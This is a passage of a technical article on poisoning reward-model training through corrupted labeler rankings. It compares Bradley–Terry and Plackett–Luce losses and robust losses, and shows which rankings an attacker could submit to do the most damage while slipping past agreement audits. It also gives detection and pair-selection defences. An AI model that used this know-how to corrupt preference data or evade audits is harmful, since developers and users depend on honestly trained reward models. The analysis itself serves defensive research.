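They attribute the overfitting to repetition. Each response in a k-way ranking appears in k−1 pairs, so shuffling the pairs can spread it across as many as k−1 separate updates. For a 9-way ranking, one pass over the pairs can train the model on the same response eight times. Their reward models also overfitted quickly when trained for several passes over grouped data, which supports this explanation.

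With shuffled pairs, the model could also train on a reversed ranking in up to 36 separate updates instead of one, each another chance to memorize the false order. It is harder to predict whether this makes poisoning worse. Memorizing a few particular responses might do little harm elsewhere, or the repeated updates might change how the model scores responses in general. Ouyang and colleagues compared ways to train on ordinary labels, so their result doesn't settle the question for poisoned ones.

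Shuffling also disturbs the cancellation within a ranking. When all 36 pairs of a reversed ranking enter one update, the false wins and losses of response 5 balance exactly. When shuffling spreads those pairs over many updates, some push its score up and others push it down, with the weights changing in between. They should still roughly cancel, but an attacker or defender can rely on the exact totals only if training is grouped. Grouping is also a separate choice from averaging, since a developer can process all of a prompt's pairs in one update without dividing their loss by the number of pairs.

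### When many people rank the same responses

These pulls are for a single training step. The final scores can be quite different, because uncorrupted rankings of the same responses pull in the opposite direction.

Suppose 90% of honest rankings put response A above response B, and an attacker reverses a random 10% of the rankings. Out of every 100 rankings, the 90 untouched ones include 81 that favor A. The 10 reversed ones originally included 9 that favored A and 1 that favored B, so 1 now favors A. The total is 82, so Bradley–Terry fits an 82% preference for A, and the score gap between A and B shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52.

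This follows from the formula for the pull. At the best fit, the pulls on each response add up to zero over the data, so its actual wins equal its expected wins. Hamilton and colleagues call this equality the retrodictive criterion. With only two responses, matching the wins means matching the preference exactly, but with more, the fit can match every response's total wins and still miss individual pairs.

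The four responses from before show the difference. Suppose honest labelers' preferences follow Bradley–Terry scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D, and an attacker again reverses a random 10% of the rankings. The best-fitting scores become about 2.07, 1.39, 0.68 and 0. In the corrupted data A beats D 86.2% of the time, but the fitted scores predict 88.8%. They also slightly underestimate how often A beats B and C, which offsets the overestimate against D, so A's predicted total wins match the data.

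The scores keep the same order in both examples. Random reversals bring each response's average number of wins closer to the middle, but as long as fewer than half the rankings are reversed, the responses with the most wins under honest labeling still have the most. The reversals also shrink the gaps between scores, especially where honest labelers agree most. With 10% of rankings reversed, a preference of 99% falls to 89.2%, which cuts the score gap by more than half, and no pair's preference can exceed 90%.

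Collecting more data at the same rate of corruption doesn't help. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, splitting honest rankings into pairs and fitting Bradley–Terry recovers the true reward as the number of rankings grows, even though the pairs within a ranking aren't independent. If 10% of the rankings are always reversed, the fit converges to the compressed scores instead, so a hundred thousand rankings only give a more precise estimate of the 82% than a thousand do.

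### When each prompt has one ranking

All this assumes that many labelers rank the same responses. If a prompt has only one ranking and the attacker reverses it, there is no clean ranking of those responses to offset it.

The Bradley–Terry model can't produce finite scores from one ranking if each response has its own free score. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the condition for finite estimates is that, however we divide the items into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. A single ranking always fails this test because no response beats the top one. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by moving the scores further apart, and if the ranking is reversed, it moves them apart in the wrong order.

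A real reward model computes all its scores with the same weights, which limits this effect. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model for one pass over 33,000 prompts, with roughly one ranking per prompt. In such a dataset, the evidence against a reversed ranking comes from other prompts. If the reversal favors rude answers over polite ones, thousands of uncorrupted rankings push the shared weights the other way, and the model may still score the poisoned prompt's responses correctly.

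This protection depends on the other prompts containing the same kind of contrast. For example, if the attacker reverses every ranking that compares two ways of answering questions about a rare disease, the model may learn little about that choice from uncorrupted rankings on other subjects. The corrupted rankings could then be a tiny share of the dataset but nearly all the evidence on the point the attacker cares about.

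## How the Plackett–Luce loss weights the same ranking

Reversing a 9-way ranking creates 36 false comparisons under the all-pairs loss but only eight false choices under the Plackett–Luce loss, one for each time the labeler picks the best of the remaining responses. Switching from all pairs to Plackett–Luce reduces the overall damage from one bad ranking, but it reduces the damage to the best response only slightly.

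The loss predates reward models for language models. Xia, Liu and colleagues proposed it in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (2008), under the name ListMLE, for problems such as ordering documents in a search. Lambert gives Starling 7B and 34B, two popular early chatbots, as examples of its use in RLHF. According to the documentation for *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, the smaller reward model, developers built it from Llama2-7B-Chat and trained it on Nectar, a dataset based on GPT-4's preferences, with the k-way loss that Zhu and colleagues analyze. *Starling-RM-34B* lists the same loss and dataset for a larger reward model built from Yi-34B-Chat. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls such reward models "a natural fit" for training methods like GRPO, which generate several responses to each prompt.

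### The pull from each choice

The Plackett–Luce loss has one term for each of the k−1 choices:

loss = sum over choices of (log[sum of exp s(j) over the responses still available] − s(picked response)).

At each choice, the model gives every available response a probability of being picked, which we can call its share:

share(i) = exp s(i) / [sum of exp s(j) over the responses still available].

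Differentiating one term gives a pull of 1 − share on the response the labeler picks and −share on every other available response. Responses that have already left the list get no pull from that choice. Adding up the choices gives

pull(i) = (1 if the labeler picks i, 0 if i comes last) − (sum of i's shares over all the choices where it is available).

*A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) connects this model to Luce's choice axiom, under which the preference between any two options doesn't depend on the others on the list. So when A leaves the list, the shares of B, C and D all grow by the same factor. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for A to D, that factor is 2.8, so B's share rises from 0.24 to 0.67 and D's from 0.03 to 0.09.

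It helps to add one more choice at the end, where the labeler picks the last response from a list of one. This adds nothing to the loss, but now the labeler picks every response exactly once, and the loss becomes

loss = (sum over positions p of log[exp s(p) + … + exp s(k)]) − (sum of all scores).

The second sum is the same for every order of the responses, so the order affects the loss only through the normalizing sums inside the logarithms. In the all-pairs loss, the normalizing terms don't depend on the order, and the order matters only through how many comparisons each response wins.

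As a result, the change in a response's pull no longer depends only on how many places the response moves. It also depends on the current scores, and the pull can change even on responses that haven't moved. Suppose an attacker swaps A and B in the clean order A, B, C, D, again with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The pull on A falls by 0.84 and the pull on B rises by 0.67. The pulls on C and D also rise, by 0.13 and 0.05, because the second choice now includes A instead of B, and A's higher score leaves C and D with smaller shares. Under the all-pairs loss, the same swap lowers the pull on A by 1, raises the pull on B by 1 and doesn't change the pulls on C and D. Under Plackett–Luce, a swap affects unmoved responses only if they are further down the ranking, since those above have already left the list.

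### Why last place weighs more than first

At the start of training, when all four scores are equal, each available response has a share of 1/4 in the first choice, 1/3 in the second and 1/2 in the third. The clean ranking then gives these pulls:

| Response | Plackett–Luce pull | All-pairs pull |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.75 | +1.5 |
| B | +0.42 | +0.5 |
| C | −0.08 | −0.5 |
| D | −1.08 | −1.5 |

When all scores are equal, the all-pairs loss pulls first place up as hard as it pulls last place down, but the Plackett–Luce loss pulls harder on last place. The labeler picks A once, and then A leaves the list, so its pull can never exceed 1. D stays on the list through all three choices and is never picked, so its pull is −(1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2). With nine responses, the pull is +0.89 on first place and −1.83 on last place.

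The asymmetry arises because the Plackett–Luce model builds the ranking from the top down. A model that picked the worst response first, then the worst of the rest, would give more weight to first place.

A ranking and its reversal therefore don't cancel out under Plackett–Luce. Suppose half of the labelers rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each response beats each of the others half the time, so the all-pairs loss gives all three the same score. Plackett–Luce puts B about 0.35 points above A and C, because A and C each come last in half of the rankings and B never does.

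### The same reversal under Plackett–Luce

Suppose again that the scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the attacker reverses the ranking to D, C, B, A.

| Response | Score | Clean pull | Reversed pull | Change | Change under all-pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +0.36 | −2.04 | −2.40 | −3 |
| B | 2 | +0.10 | +0.25 | +0.15 | −1 |
| C | 1 | −0.06 | +0.82 | +0.89 | +1 |
| D | 0 | −0.39 | +0.97 | +1.36 | +3 |

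In the reversed ranking, A has the largest share in all three choices (0.64, 0.67 and 0.73) but is never chosen, so its pull is the negative sum of those shares, −2.04. D appears in only one choice, where it is chosen with a share of only 0.03, and its pull is +0.97.

The reversal moves B from second place to third. The all-pairs loss lowers B's pull by 1, but Plackett–Luce raises it slightly. In the clean ranking, B wins a choice in which it is already the favorite. In the reversed ranking, it beats A, which has a share of 0.73, so the win adds more to B's pull. That increase slightly outweighs the effect of the extra choice that B loses. A is therefore the only response whose pull falls under Plackett–Luce, and its fall equals the combined rise of the other three.

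The Plackett–Luce loss rises by 6, from 1.16 to 7.16, with the three choices contributing 3, 2 and 1. The all-pairs loss rises by 10.

All-pairs pulls are larger overall, for clean rankings as well as corrupted ones, so it also helps to compare the two kinds of ranking within each loss. The reversed ranking's absolute pulls add up to 4.5 times the clean ranking's total under Plackett–Luce and 6.2 times under all-pairs. For A alone, the ratio is nearly six under both losses.

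### When 10% of the rankings are reversed

Suppose many people rank the same four responses. Their honest rankings follow a Plackett–Luce model with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and an attacker reverses a random 10% of them. The pairs have the same probabilities as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, so the all-pairs fit again gives scores of about 2.07, 1.39, 0.68 and 0. Fitting Plackett–Luce to the same rankings gives about 2.21, 1.57, 0.82 and 0.

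Plackett–Luce therefore keeps slightly more of the distance between best and worst than all-pairs does, but less of the gap between the top two, A and B. That gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.63, compared with 0.68 under all-pairs, while the gap between C and D shrinks only to 0.82. The reversed rankings usually put A last, where the loss lowers scores most strongly, so they lower A's score more than they raise D's.

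Without the attack, both the Plackett–Luce fit and the all-pairs fit would approach the true scores as the number of rankings grew. Zhu and colleagues prove this and show that the Plackett–Luce loss uses honest data more efficiently in the long run. The attack makes the two fits differ because a reversed Plackett–Luce ranking generally doesn't follow a Plackett–Luce model. A developer could fit both and treat a disagreement as a warning, but it wouldn't prove tampering, because honest labelers don't follow the model exactly either.

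### How the damage grows with k

In a single choice, the picked response gains 1 minus its share, and the other available responses together lose the same amount. The absolute pulls from one choice therefore add up to at most 2, and those from a whole ranking to at most 2(k−1).

A reversal approaches this limit when the scores are far apart and agree with the clean ranking. The best response then has a share of almost 1 in every choice and loses all k−1 of them, while each of the others wins one choice in which its share was almost 0. The pulls are about −(k−1) for the best response and +1 for each of the rest, so their sizes add up to about 2(k−1). The clean ranking's pulls are close to zero at these scores, so the attack changes the pulls by about the same total.

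Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit for the gradient itself. In their setting, each score depends linearly on the response's features, and the gradient from one ranking is at most 2k times as long as the longest feature vector.

Here are the total changes in pull from reversing one ranking:

| Loss | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs, pooled | 2 | 8 | 24 | 40 |
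| Plackett–Luce, scores far apart | 2 | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| Plackett–Luce, equal scores | 2 | 4.67 | 8.63 | 11.42 |
| All-pairs, averaged per ranking | 2 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.11 |

Under Plackett–Luce, the total grows roughly in proportion to k, whether the scores are equal or far apart, while with pooled pairs it grows roughly with the square of k.

When the scores are far apart, this improvement doesn't extend to the best response. In a reversed 9-way ranking, the downward pull on its score is 8 under both Plackett–Luce and pooled pairs. The improvement comes from the other responses. With pooled pairs, the upward pull is 8 on the worst response, 6 on the next worst, and so on, but under Plackett–Luce it is only 1 on each of them. Switching to Plackett–Luce would therefore do little to hinder an attacker who mainly wants to make the reward model undervalue the best response.

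Normalization can matter more than the choice of model. For a reversed 9-way ranking, replacing pooled pairs with Plackett–Luce cuts the total from 40 to at most 16. Keeping Bradley–Terry and averaging each ranking's loss over its pairs cuts it to 1.11. Dividing the Plackett–Luce loss by the number of choices gives a total of 2 when the scores are far apart. So Plackett–Luce gives a reversed ranking less weight than all-pairs if neither loss is normalized, but more if both are.

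Zhu and colleagues average both losses over rankings without dividing by the number of pairs or choices within each ranking. They assume that every ranking has the same length, so dividing would only rescale the whole loss.

In a dataset with both 4-way and 9-way rankings, plain Plackett–Luce makes the longer ones better targets, but less so than pooled pairs do. If scores are far apart, reversing a 9-way ranking changes the pulls 2.7 times as much as reversing a 4-way ranking, compared with 5 times for pooled pairs. Dividing the Plackett–Luce loss by the number of choices makes the change equal for both ranking lengths.

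### The worst order for the current scores

Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 orders, but finding the order with the highest Plackett–Luce loss only requires sorting the responses from the lowest current score to the highest. Wu and colleagues prove this by swapping adjacent responses.

Swapping two adjacent responses in a ranking raises the loss if the upper one has the higher score. In the formula with the normalizing sums, the second part is the sum of all scores, which the swap doesn't change. The normalizing sums that start at or above the upper place contain both responses before and after the swap, and those that start below the lower place contain neither, so they don't change either. Only the sum that starts at the lower place changes. It now includes the higher-scored response instead of the lower-scored one, which increases the sum and therefore the loss.

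For example, swapping A and B in the order A, B, C, D changes the second sum from exp 2 + exp 1 + exp 0 to exp 3 + exp 1 + exp 0. This raises its logarithm from 2.41 to 3.17, and so raises the loss by 0.76.

Repeating such swaps always leads to the order of ascending scores, because any other order still contains a response directly above a lower-scored one. Each swap raises the loss, so no order has a higher loss than the ascending one. If some responses have equal scores, their relative order doesn't affect the loss.

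Xia and colleagues had earlier stated a closely related property without printing the proof. If a lower-scored response is ranked above a higher-scored one, exchanging the two never raises the loss, even if they aren't neighbors. The order that maximizes this loss also maximizes the all-pairs loss.

"Worst" here means worst under the reward model's current scores, which may poorly reflect the quality of the responses. If the model has learned the clean order, the worst ranking is the reversal. If training has just begun and the scores are equal, every order of four responses has the same loss of 3.18. Labelers usually submit rankings before training starts and can't see the scores, so an attacker among them can only guess the worst order, and the reversal is a sensible guess. The theorem also covers only the loss on a single ranking, so an attacker who wants the finished reward model to favor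 a particular kind of response might do better with another order.

### A loss that allows for bad rankings

Wu and colleagues use the worst order to build a loss that is meant to tolerate unreliable rankings. Ordinary training assumes that the observed ranking is correct with probability 1. They instead imagine an adversary who can move up to a fraction ρ of that probability to other orders. The adversary does the most damage by putting all of it on the worst order, so the loss becomes

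robust loss = (1−ρ) × loss of the observed ranking + ρ × loss of the worst order.

They apply this to a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. A response's score comes from how much more likely the language model is to write it than a fixed reference model is. But the theorem holds for any scores, so a developer could also use this formula to train a reward model.

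For scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and ρ = 0.1, the robust loss raises the clean ranking's loss from 1.16 to 1.76 and reduces the pull on A from 0.36 to 0.12. The reversed ranking is already the worst order, so both parts of the formula are equal and the pull on A stays at −2.04. The robust loss therefore reduces the pull of rankings that agree with the model, not of those that contradict it, which keeps the model from becoming too confident in its current order.

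The robust loss can backfire when many people rank the same responses. Suppose every honest labeler prefers A to B and an attacker reverses 10% of the labels. The ordinary loss gives a score gap of 2.20. With ρ = 0.1, the robust loss moves a tenth of A's 90% share to B, leaving 81% for A and 19% for B. The gap shrinks to 1.45, which adds to the attacker's effect.

The robust loss is more useful when each prompt has only one ranking and nothing else stops the ordinary loss from pushing the scores apart in the wrong order. Once the model's scores follow that reversed order, the clean order has the highest loss, and the robust loss starts to pull the scores toward it. With two responses and ρ = 0.1, this keeps the false gap from growing beyond 2.20 points. The same limit applies to correct labels, so the model also learns less from good rankings. Wu and colleagues, whose experiments showed the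 clearest gains under severe corruption, list the need to tune ρ as a limitation.

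## Which changes of position do the most damage

Reversing a ranking flips every pair in it. If the reward model's scores agree with the clean order, a reversal also raises both losses more than any other reordering does. But an attacker may care about only one response, and under Plackett–Luce, moving just the best response to last place lowers that response's score more than a full reversal does.

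### One response moved from end to end

Moving the best response to last place and moving the worst to first place each flip k−1 pairs, so an audit that counts flipped pairs can't tell them apart. Here is what they do to the responses A, B, C and D with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0:

| Corrupted ranking | Flipped pairs | All-pairs: rise in loss | All-pairs: pull | Plackett–Luce: rise in loss | Plackett–Luce: pull |
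|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best to last (B, C, D, A) | 3 | 6 | A −2.56 | 5.50 | A −2.44 |
| Worst to first (D, A, B, C) | 3 | 6 | D +2.56 | 3.00 | D +0.97 |
| Reversal (D, C, B, A) | 6 | 10 | A −2.56, D +2.56 | 6.00 | A −2.04, D +0.97 |

The two single moves are symmetric under the all-pairs loss. A gets no wins instead of the expected 2.56 when it comes last, and D gets three instead of the expected 0.44 when it comes first, a difference of 2.56 wins in each case.

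Plackett–Luce treats them very differently. Demoting A raises the loss by almost as much as reversing the whole ranking, with half as many flipped pairs. Promoting D raises it by only half as much as the reversal. The reason is visible in the loss from each choice:

| Ranking | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (A, B, C, D) | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.16 |
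| Best to last (B, C, D, A) | 1.44 | 2.17 | 3.05 | 6.66 |
| Worst to first (D, A, B, C) | 3.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 4.16 |
| Reversal (D, C, B, A) | 3.44 | 2.41 | 1.31 | 7.16 |

When D is promoted, the labeler makes one very surprising choice, which removes D from the list. The remaining choices put A, B and C in their proper order, so they add no more to the loss than the choices in the clean ranking. When A is demoted, the labeler passes it over in all three choices. Each choice is more surprising than the last because A's remaining rivals are weaker. The model gives A a probability of 0.64 in the first choice, 0.84 in the second and 0.95 in the third. The pull on A is minus the sum of these probabilities.

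This also explains why the reversal lowers A less than the single move does. In the reversed ranking, D and C leave first, so B, the strongest rival, remains until the end and A's share never rises above 0.73. If B leaves first, A soon faces only weak rivals, and the model assigns a higher probability to the labeler picking A. For any scores, the ranking that lowers a response most puts it last and the others in descending order of score.

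Moving A alone to last place even does more to close the gap between A and D than reversing the whole ranking. The difference between the pulls on D and A is 3.32 for the single move and 3.01 for the reversal. Under the all-pairs loss, the reversal is clearly more effective, with a difference of 5.13 against 3.13 for the single move.

The asymmetry between demoting the best response and promoting the worst grows with the length of the ranking. For nine responses with scores from 8 down to 0, moving the best to last gives it a Plackett–Luce pull of −7.34 and raises the loss by 33.3. Moving the worst to first gives it a pull of only +1.00 and raises the loss by 8. A full reversal raises the loss by 36. Under the all-pairs loss, either move alone raises the loss by 36, and a full reversal raises it by 120.

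However, the asymmetry is absent at the start of training. If all four scores are equal, moving A from first to last lowers its Plackett–Luce pull by 1.83, and moving D from last to first raises D's pull by the same amount. Much of D's increase comes from its removal from the later choices, where its shares would have been 1/3 and 1/2. Once the model has learned to give D a low score, D's shares in those choices are small, so removing it from them adds little to its pull. As the scores move further apart, the pull on a demoted best response approaches −(k−1), while the pull on a promoted worst response approaches +1.

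Like the heavier pull on last place, the asymmetry comes from building the ranking from the top down, not from anything special about good responses. *Learning Rank Functionals* (2014) describes a reverse Plackett–Luce model, which eliminates the worst item first, then the worst of the rest. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) trains such elimination models by reversing the training rankings. If the chance of eliminating a response is proportional to exp(−s), the sizes of the two pulls in our four-response example swap. Promoting D now gives it a pull of +2.44, while demoting A gives it only −0.97. A developer who worries more about attackers burying good responses than promoting bad ones could therefore prefer the elimination model, although it is more vulnerable to promotions.

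### Does Plackett–Luce mainly weight the top?

The Plackett–Luce model picks the best response first, which suggests that mistakes at the top of a ranking matter most. Wu and colleagues give a similar explanation for why promoting a lower-ranked response to first place harms training more than swapping two near-tied neighbors. They say that such promotions corrupt the "early stagewise choices that dominate the likelihood".

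The first choice in a ranking is made from the most options, so it usually contributes the most to the loss. In the clean ranking of A to D, it accounts for 38% of the total loss, and when D is promoted to first place, it accounts for the entire increase. But a promotion to first place can flip three pairs in a 4-way ranking, while a swap of neighbors flips only one, so comparing the two changes doesn't isolate the effect of position.

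Swapping neighbors at different places in the ranking is a fairer test, because every such swap flips exactly one pair. In our example the two neighbors are also always one point apart:

| Neighbors swapped | All-pairs: rise in loss | Plackett–Luce: rise in loss | Plackett–Luce: change in each pull if scores are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
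| C and D | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The all-pairs loss penalizes a swap equally wherever it occurs in the ranking, whereas Plackett–Luce, contrary to common belief, penalizes it most at the bottom.

Swapping A and B makes the first choice less probable, which raises its loss by one point. But A is then available for the second choice, where it is a stronger favorite than B would have been, so the loss on that choice falls by 0.24. Swapping the bottom two items has no such offset because only one item is left to choose afterward.

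The same reasoning gives a formula. When the attacker swaps two neighbors with scores a (upper) and b (lower), and R is the sum of exp s over the responses below them, the loss changes by

log(exp a + R) − log(exp b + R).

At the bottom of the ranking, R is 0, so a swap changes the loss by exactly a − b. Anywhere else R is positive, and the same gap in scores changes the loss by less. Swapping two responses with equal scores doesn't change the loss, but it still changes the pulls on those scores. At the start of training, swapping the top two of nine responses changes the pull on each by 1/8, while swapping the bottom two changes the pull on each by 1.

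Search engine researchers noticed long ago that the loss doesn't emphasize the top of the ranking, and they considered this a defect. In *Position-Aware ListMLE*, Lan, Zhu and colleagues write that the top-down form of the loss only "seems to reflect" the importance of position. They argue that all positions are equally important because the chain rule of probability lets us factor the probability of a ranking starting from any position. They are right about the factoring, so writing the formula from the top down doesn't show that the loss emphasizes the top. But it doesn't follow that all positions are equally important, as the table of swaps shows.

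Lan and colleagues also give an example with five documents. One scoring function swaps the top two, which raises the loss by 0.10 over a correct order. Another reverses the last three, which raises it by 1.61. They conclude that mistakes at the top raise the loss less, but reversing three documents flips three pairs, while swapping two flips only one. If the second function swapped only the last two documents, the loss would rise by 0.69. That is still about seven times the increase from the mistake at the top, although the gap between the last two scores is also about three times as large. The fairer comparison still supports their conclusion, but their example exaggerates the difference.

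One remedy is to multiply the loss from each choice by a weight that decreases down the ranking. *Learning Rank Functionals* proposes this kind of weighting because measures of search quality often emphasize the first few results and effectively ignore the rest. A decade later, *Listwise Generative Retrieval Models via a Sequential Learning Process* (2024) still describes the plain loss as ignoring the importance of position and uses the weighted version to correct this.

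The common belief is true for a loss weighted in this way. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on the three choices, swapping A and B raises the loss by 0.88, while swapping C and D raises it by 0.33. The weights also narrow the difference between demoting A and promoting D. They reduce the pull on a demoted A from −2.44 to −1.38, because most of that pull comes from the later choices. A promoted D keeps its full pull of +0.97, because D appears only in the first choice. Adding these weights to make the top of the ranking more accurate therefore also makes promotions more powerful relative to demotions.

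### Near-ties and wide gaps

Under the all-pairs loss, swapping two neighbors changes the pull on each by 1, whatever their scores, but raises the loss by the gap between their scores. Flipping a pair with a gap of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.1, while a gap of 3 raises it by 3. Someone looking for corrupted rankings by their high loss will therefore notice the second flip much more easily.

Correct labels offset a flip less effectively when the reward gap between the two responses is large. At a gap of 3, a correct label raises the winner with a pull of only 0.05, while a false label lowers it with a pull of 0.95, so it takes about 20 correct labels to balance one false one. At a gap of 0.1, the pulls are 0.48 and 0.52, so about one correct label balances each false one.

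Which flips do the most damage depends on whether the attacker wants to shrink a gap or change an order. Suppose many people compare A with B, and an attacker who controls 10% of the labels always votes for B. If honest labelers prefer A 95.3% of the time, A's share falls to 85.7% and the fitted gap shrinks from 3 to 1.79, but A stays ahead. If honest labelers are evenly split, A's share falls to 45% and the gap moves by only 0.20, but B now leads. If A and B differ mainly in style, the reward model may learn a preference for B's style that the honest labelers as a group don't have.

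Errors across wide gaps can also spread to other comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues cite a result by Xu and Kankanhalli that the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models both become fragile when preferences are nearly deterministic, meaning that one side almost always wins. Small changes in some preferences can then cause disproportionate changes in the predictions for others. According to the same result, Plackett–Luce is strictly less sensitive to such changes than Bradley–Terry.

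Suppose A and C each beat B 99% of the time, and nobody compares A with C. A Bradley–Terry model gives A and C the same score, so it predicts that each would beat the other half the time. If an attacker flips a random 1% of the labels comparing A with B, A's win rate falls from 99% to 98%, which halves its odds against B. The model now predicts that A would beat C 33% of the time. In a full ranking, the labeler also compares A with C, and those comparisons would keep the prediction closer to 50%. The effect is therefore a greater concern when the rankings cover different sets of responses that only partly overlap.

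Under Plackett–Luce, the effect of swapping a near-tie also depends on the responses ranked below it. When the attacker swaps two neighbors, the upper one's pull falls by its share of a list containing only itself and the responses below the pair. If the pair is far better than those responses, that share is close to 1, and the swap has about the same effect as under all-pairs. If the responses below are nearly as good, the share is much smaller, so the swap has less effect.

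Near-ties cause trouble even without an attacker. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) points out that the classical Plackett–Luce model assumes every item has a different rating. Training it to pick one document from several with the same rating can confuse it, and search data contain many such ties because there are far fewer rating levels than documents. Longer rankings make near-ties more likely. Katkuri and colleagues tested several ranking lengths partly because a longer list of robot snapshots may include some that look almost alike. Much of the honest disagreement in a long ranking is probably about such pairs, and an auditor has to separate it from corruption.

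### What an agreement check registers

The usual way to check labelers is to measure how often they agree with one another. An agreement rate counts every pair equally, so it measures only the number of flipped pairs, not how much damage each one does.

Moving a response from one end of a ranking of k responses to the other flips k−1 of the k(k−1)/2 pairs, or 2/k of them. This share falls from 50% for four responses to 22% for nine, while the change in the moved response's all-pairs pull grows from 3 to 8. In a longer ranking, a single end-to-end move therefore affects its target more while flipping a smaller share of the pairs.

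That 22% is less than the roughly 27% on which InstructGPT's honest training labelers disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues note that researchers in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time, so the labelers' disagreement wasn't a sign of unusually poor labeling.

Moving one of nine responses from one end of a ranking to the other flips 22% of the pairs relative to the labeler's honest ranking, which an auditor never sees. The auditor can compare the corrupted ranking with a colleague's, but there the flips add to ordinary disagreement. If honest labelers agree on each pair 72.6% of the time, the move lowers the expected agreement with a colleague to 62.6%. The drop would be larger in practice if people agree more about the best and worst responses than about the middle ones. Still, a ten-point drop is less than four of the ranking's 36 pairs. If it affects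 one ranking in ten, the labeler's average falls by only one point, which is less than the 1.5-point margin on InstructGPT's agreement rate for its whole group of training labelers.

An agreement rate also can't distinguish one large move from many small ones. The order 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4, 8, 9, 7 flips eight pairs, as does moving response 1 to last place. But no response moves more than two places in that order, which is what we might expect from a labeler who finds similar responses hard to separate. With scores one point apart, that order raises the all-pairs loss by 11, while the single long move raises it by 36.

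Auditors can learn more by having a second person rank some of the same responses and checking how far each response moved between the two rankings. If two labelers disagreed independently on 27.4% of pairs, the chance that they would disagree on all eight pairs involving one response would be about 1 in 31,000. Real disagreements aren't independent, though, because a labeler who spots a factual error that a colleague missed may honestly put last what the colleague put first. A long move is therefore a reason to reread the response, but doesn't by itself show that anyone cheated. Repeated moves in the same direction are stronger evidence of cheating, for example if one labeler keeps ranking source-citing responses far lower than colleagues do.

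Checking each position separately also helps. *Choosing to Rank* evaluates its models by the average log-likelihood of the choice at each position, given the items still available. An auditor could apply the same calculation to one labeler's rankings. In our 4-way example, a promoted worst response produces a high loss at the first choice and normal losses afterwards, while a demoted best response produces losses that rise from one choice to the next. Neither the total loss nor the agreement rate shows this pattern.

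The scores for such a check should come from a model trained on other labelers' rankings. A reward model that has already learned from the corrupted rankings may assign them a low loss, and one that has barely begun training gives every response about the same score, so every order has about the same loss. Even with good scores, a flipped near-tie is hard to detect, because the flip raises the loss by no more than the gap between the two responses' scores. Repeated rankings are better evidence for those pairs, but it may take many to distinguish a biased labeler from one with slightly different taste.

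## Breaking a ranking into fewer or differently weighted pairs

A developer who can't catch every corrupted ranking can still limit what each ranking contributes by training on only some of the pairs it implies. Reversing a ranking of nine responses puts 36 false comparisons into the data if the developer uses every pair, but only one if the developer keeps a single pair per ranking.

The table lists the main ways to break a ranking. A pair counts as false if it contradicts the labeler's full clean order.

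| Pairs kept | Number | Most false pairs, k = 4 | Most false pairs, k = 9 | What training no longer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | k(k−1)/2 | 6 | 36 | Nothing |
| Winner against each other response | k−1 | 3 | 8 | The order below first place |
| Neighbors only | k−1 | 3 | 8 | Direct comparisons of distant responses |
| Disjoint pairs (no response used twice) | k/2, rounded down | 2 | 4 | Every comparison between different pairs |
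| Best against worst | 1 | 1 | 1 | Everything in between |
| One random pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | Every other comparison |

Reversing the ranking reaches the maximum in every row, but a smaller change is sometimes enough. If the developer keeps only the winner's pairs, an attacker can make all eight pairs from a 9-way ranking false by moving the worst response to first place. Moving the best response to last place makes only one pair false, the one between the new winner and the old one.

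When only neighbors in the ranking are compared, reversing the ranking is the only way to make all eight pairs false, but it has little effect. Every response except the first and last gets one false win and one false loss, which cancel, so the pulls change by a total of 2, the same as for one flipped pair. The order 5, 1, 6, 2, 7, 3, 8, 4, 9 would work better for an attacker. It creates only four false pairs, but no response appears in more than one of them, so the pulls change by about 8 if the scores are far apart.

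Disjoint pairs work best if the developer draws them at random after receiving the ranking. Moving one response from one end of a nine-response ranking to the other flips eight of the 36 implied pairs. But that response appears in at most one disjoint pair, so the move creates at most one false comparison.

### How much a ranking is worth

The 36 pairs in a 9-way ranking aren't 36 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose A, B and C are equally good, so A beats each of the others half the time. If the two results were independent, A would beat both a quarter of the time. But A comes first in a third of the rankings, because whatever made the labeler like A on that occasion counts in both comparisons.

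When nine equally good responses are ranked, each is equally likely to win any number of its pairs from 0 to 8. The variance of that number is 6.7, compared with 2 for eight independent coin flips. A developer who treats the pairs as independent therefore underestimates the variance by a factor of 3.3, or (k+1)/3 for k responses. For estimating scores, the 36 pairs provide only about as much information as 11 independent ones (36/3.3).

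Poisoned pairs are overcounted in the same way. Reversing a 9-way ranking creates 36 false pairs, but they all come from a single decision, and together they change the pulls only as much as 20 flips in separate rankings would. So k(k−1)/2 correctly counts the comparisons in the file but overstates the evidence in a ranking, whether honest or corrupted.

Here is what one honest ranking is worth in independent pairs when the responses have equal true scores and labelers follow the Plackett–Luce model:

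| Method | k = 4 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce loss on the whole ranking | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| All pairs | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Disjoint pairs | 2 | 4 |
| Winner against each other response | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| One random pair | 1 | 1 |

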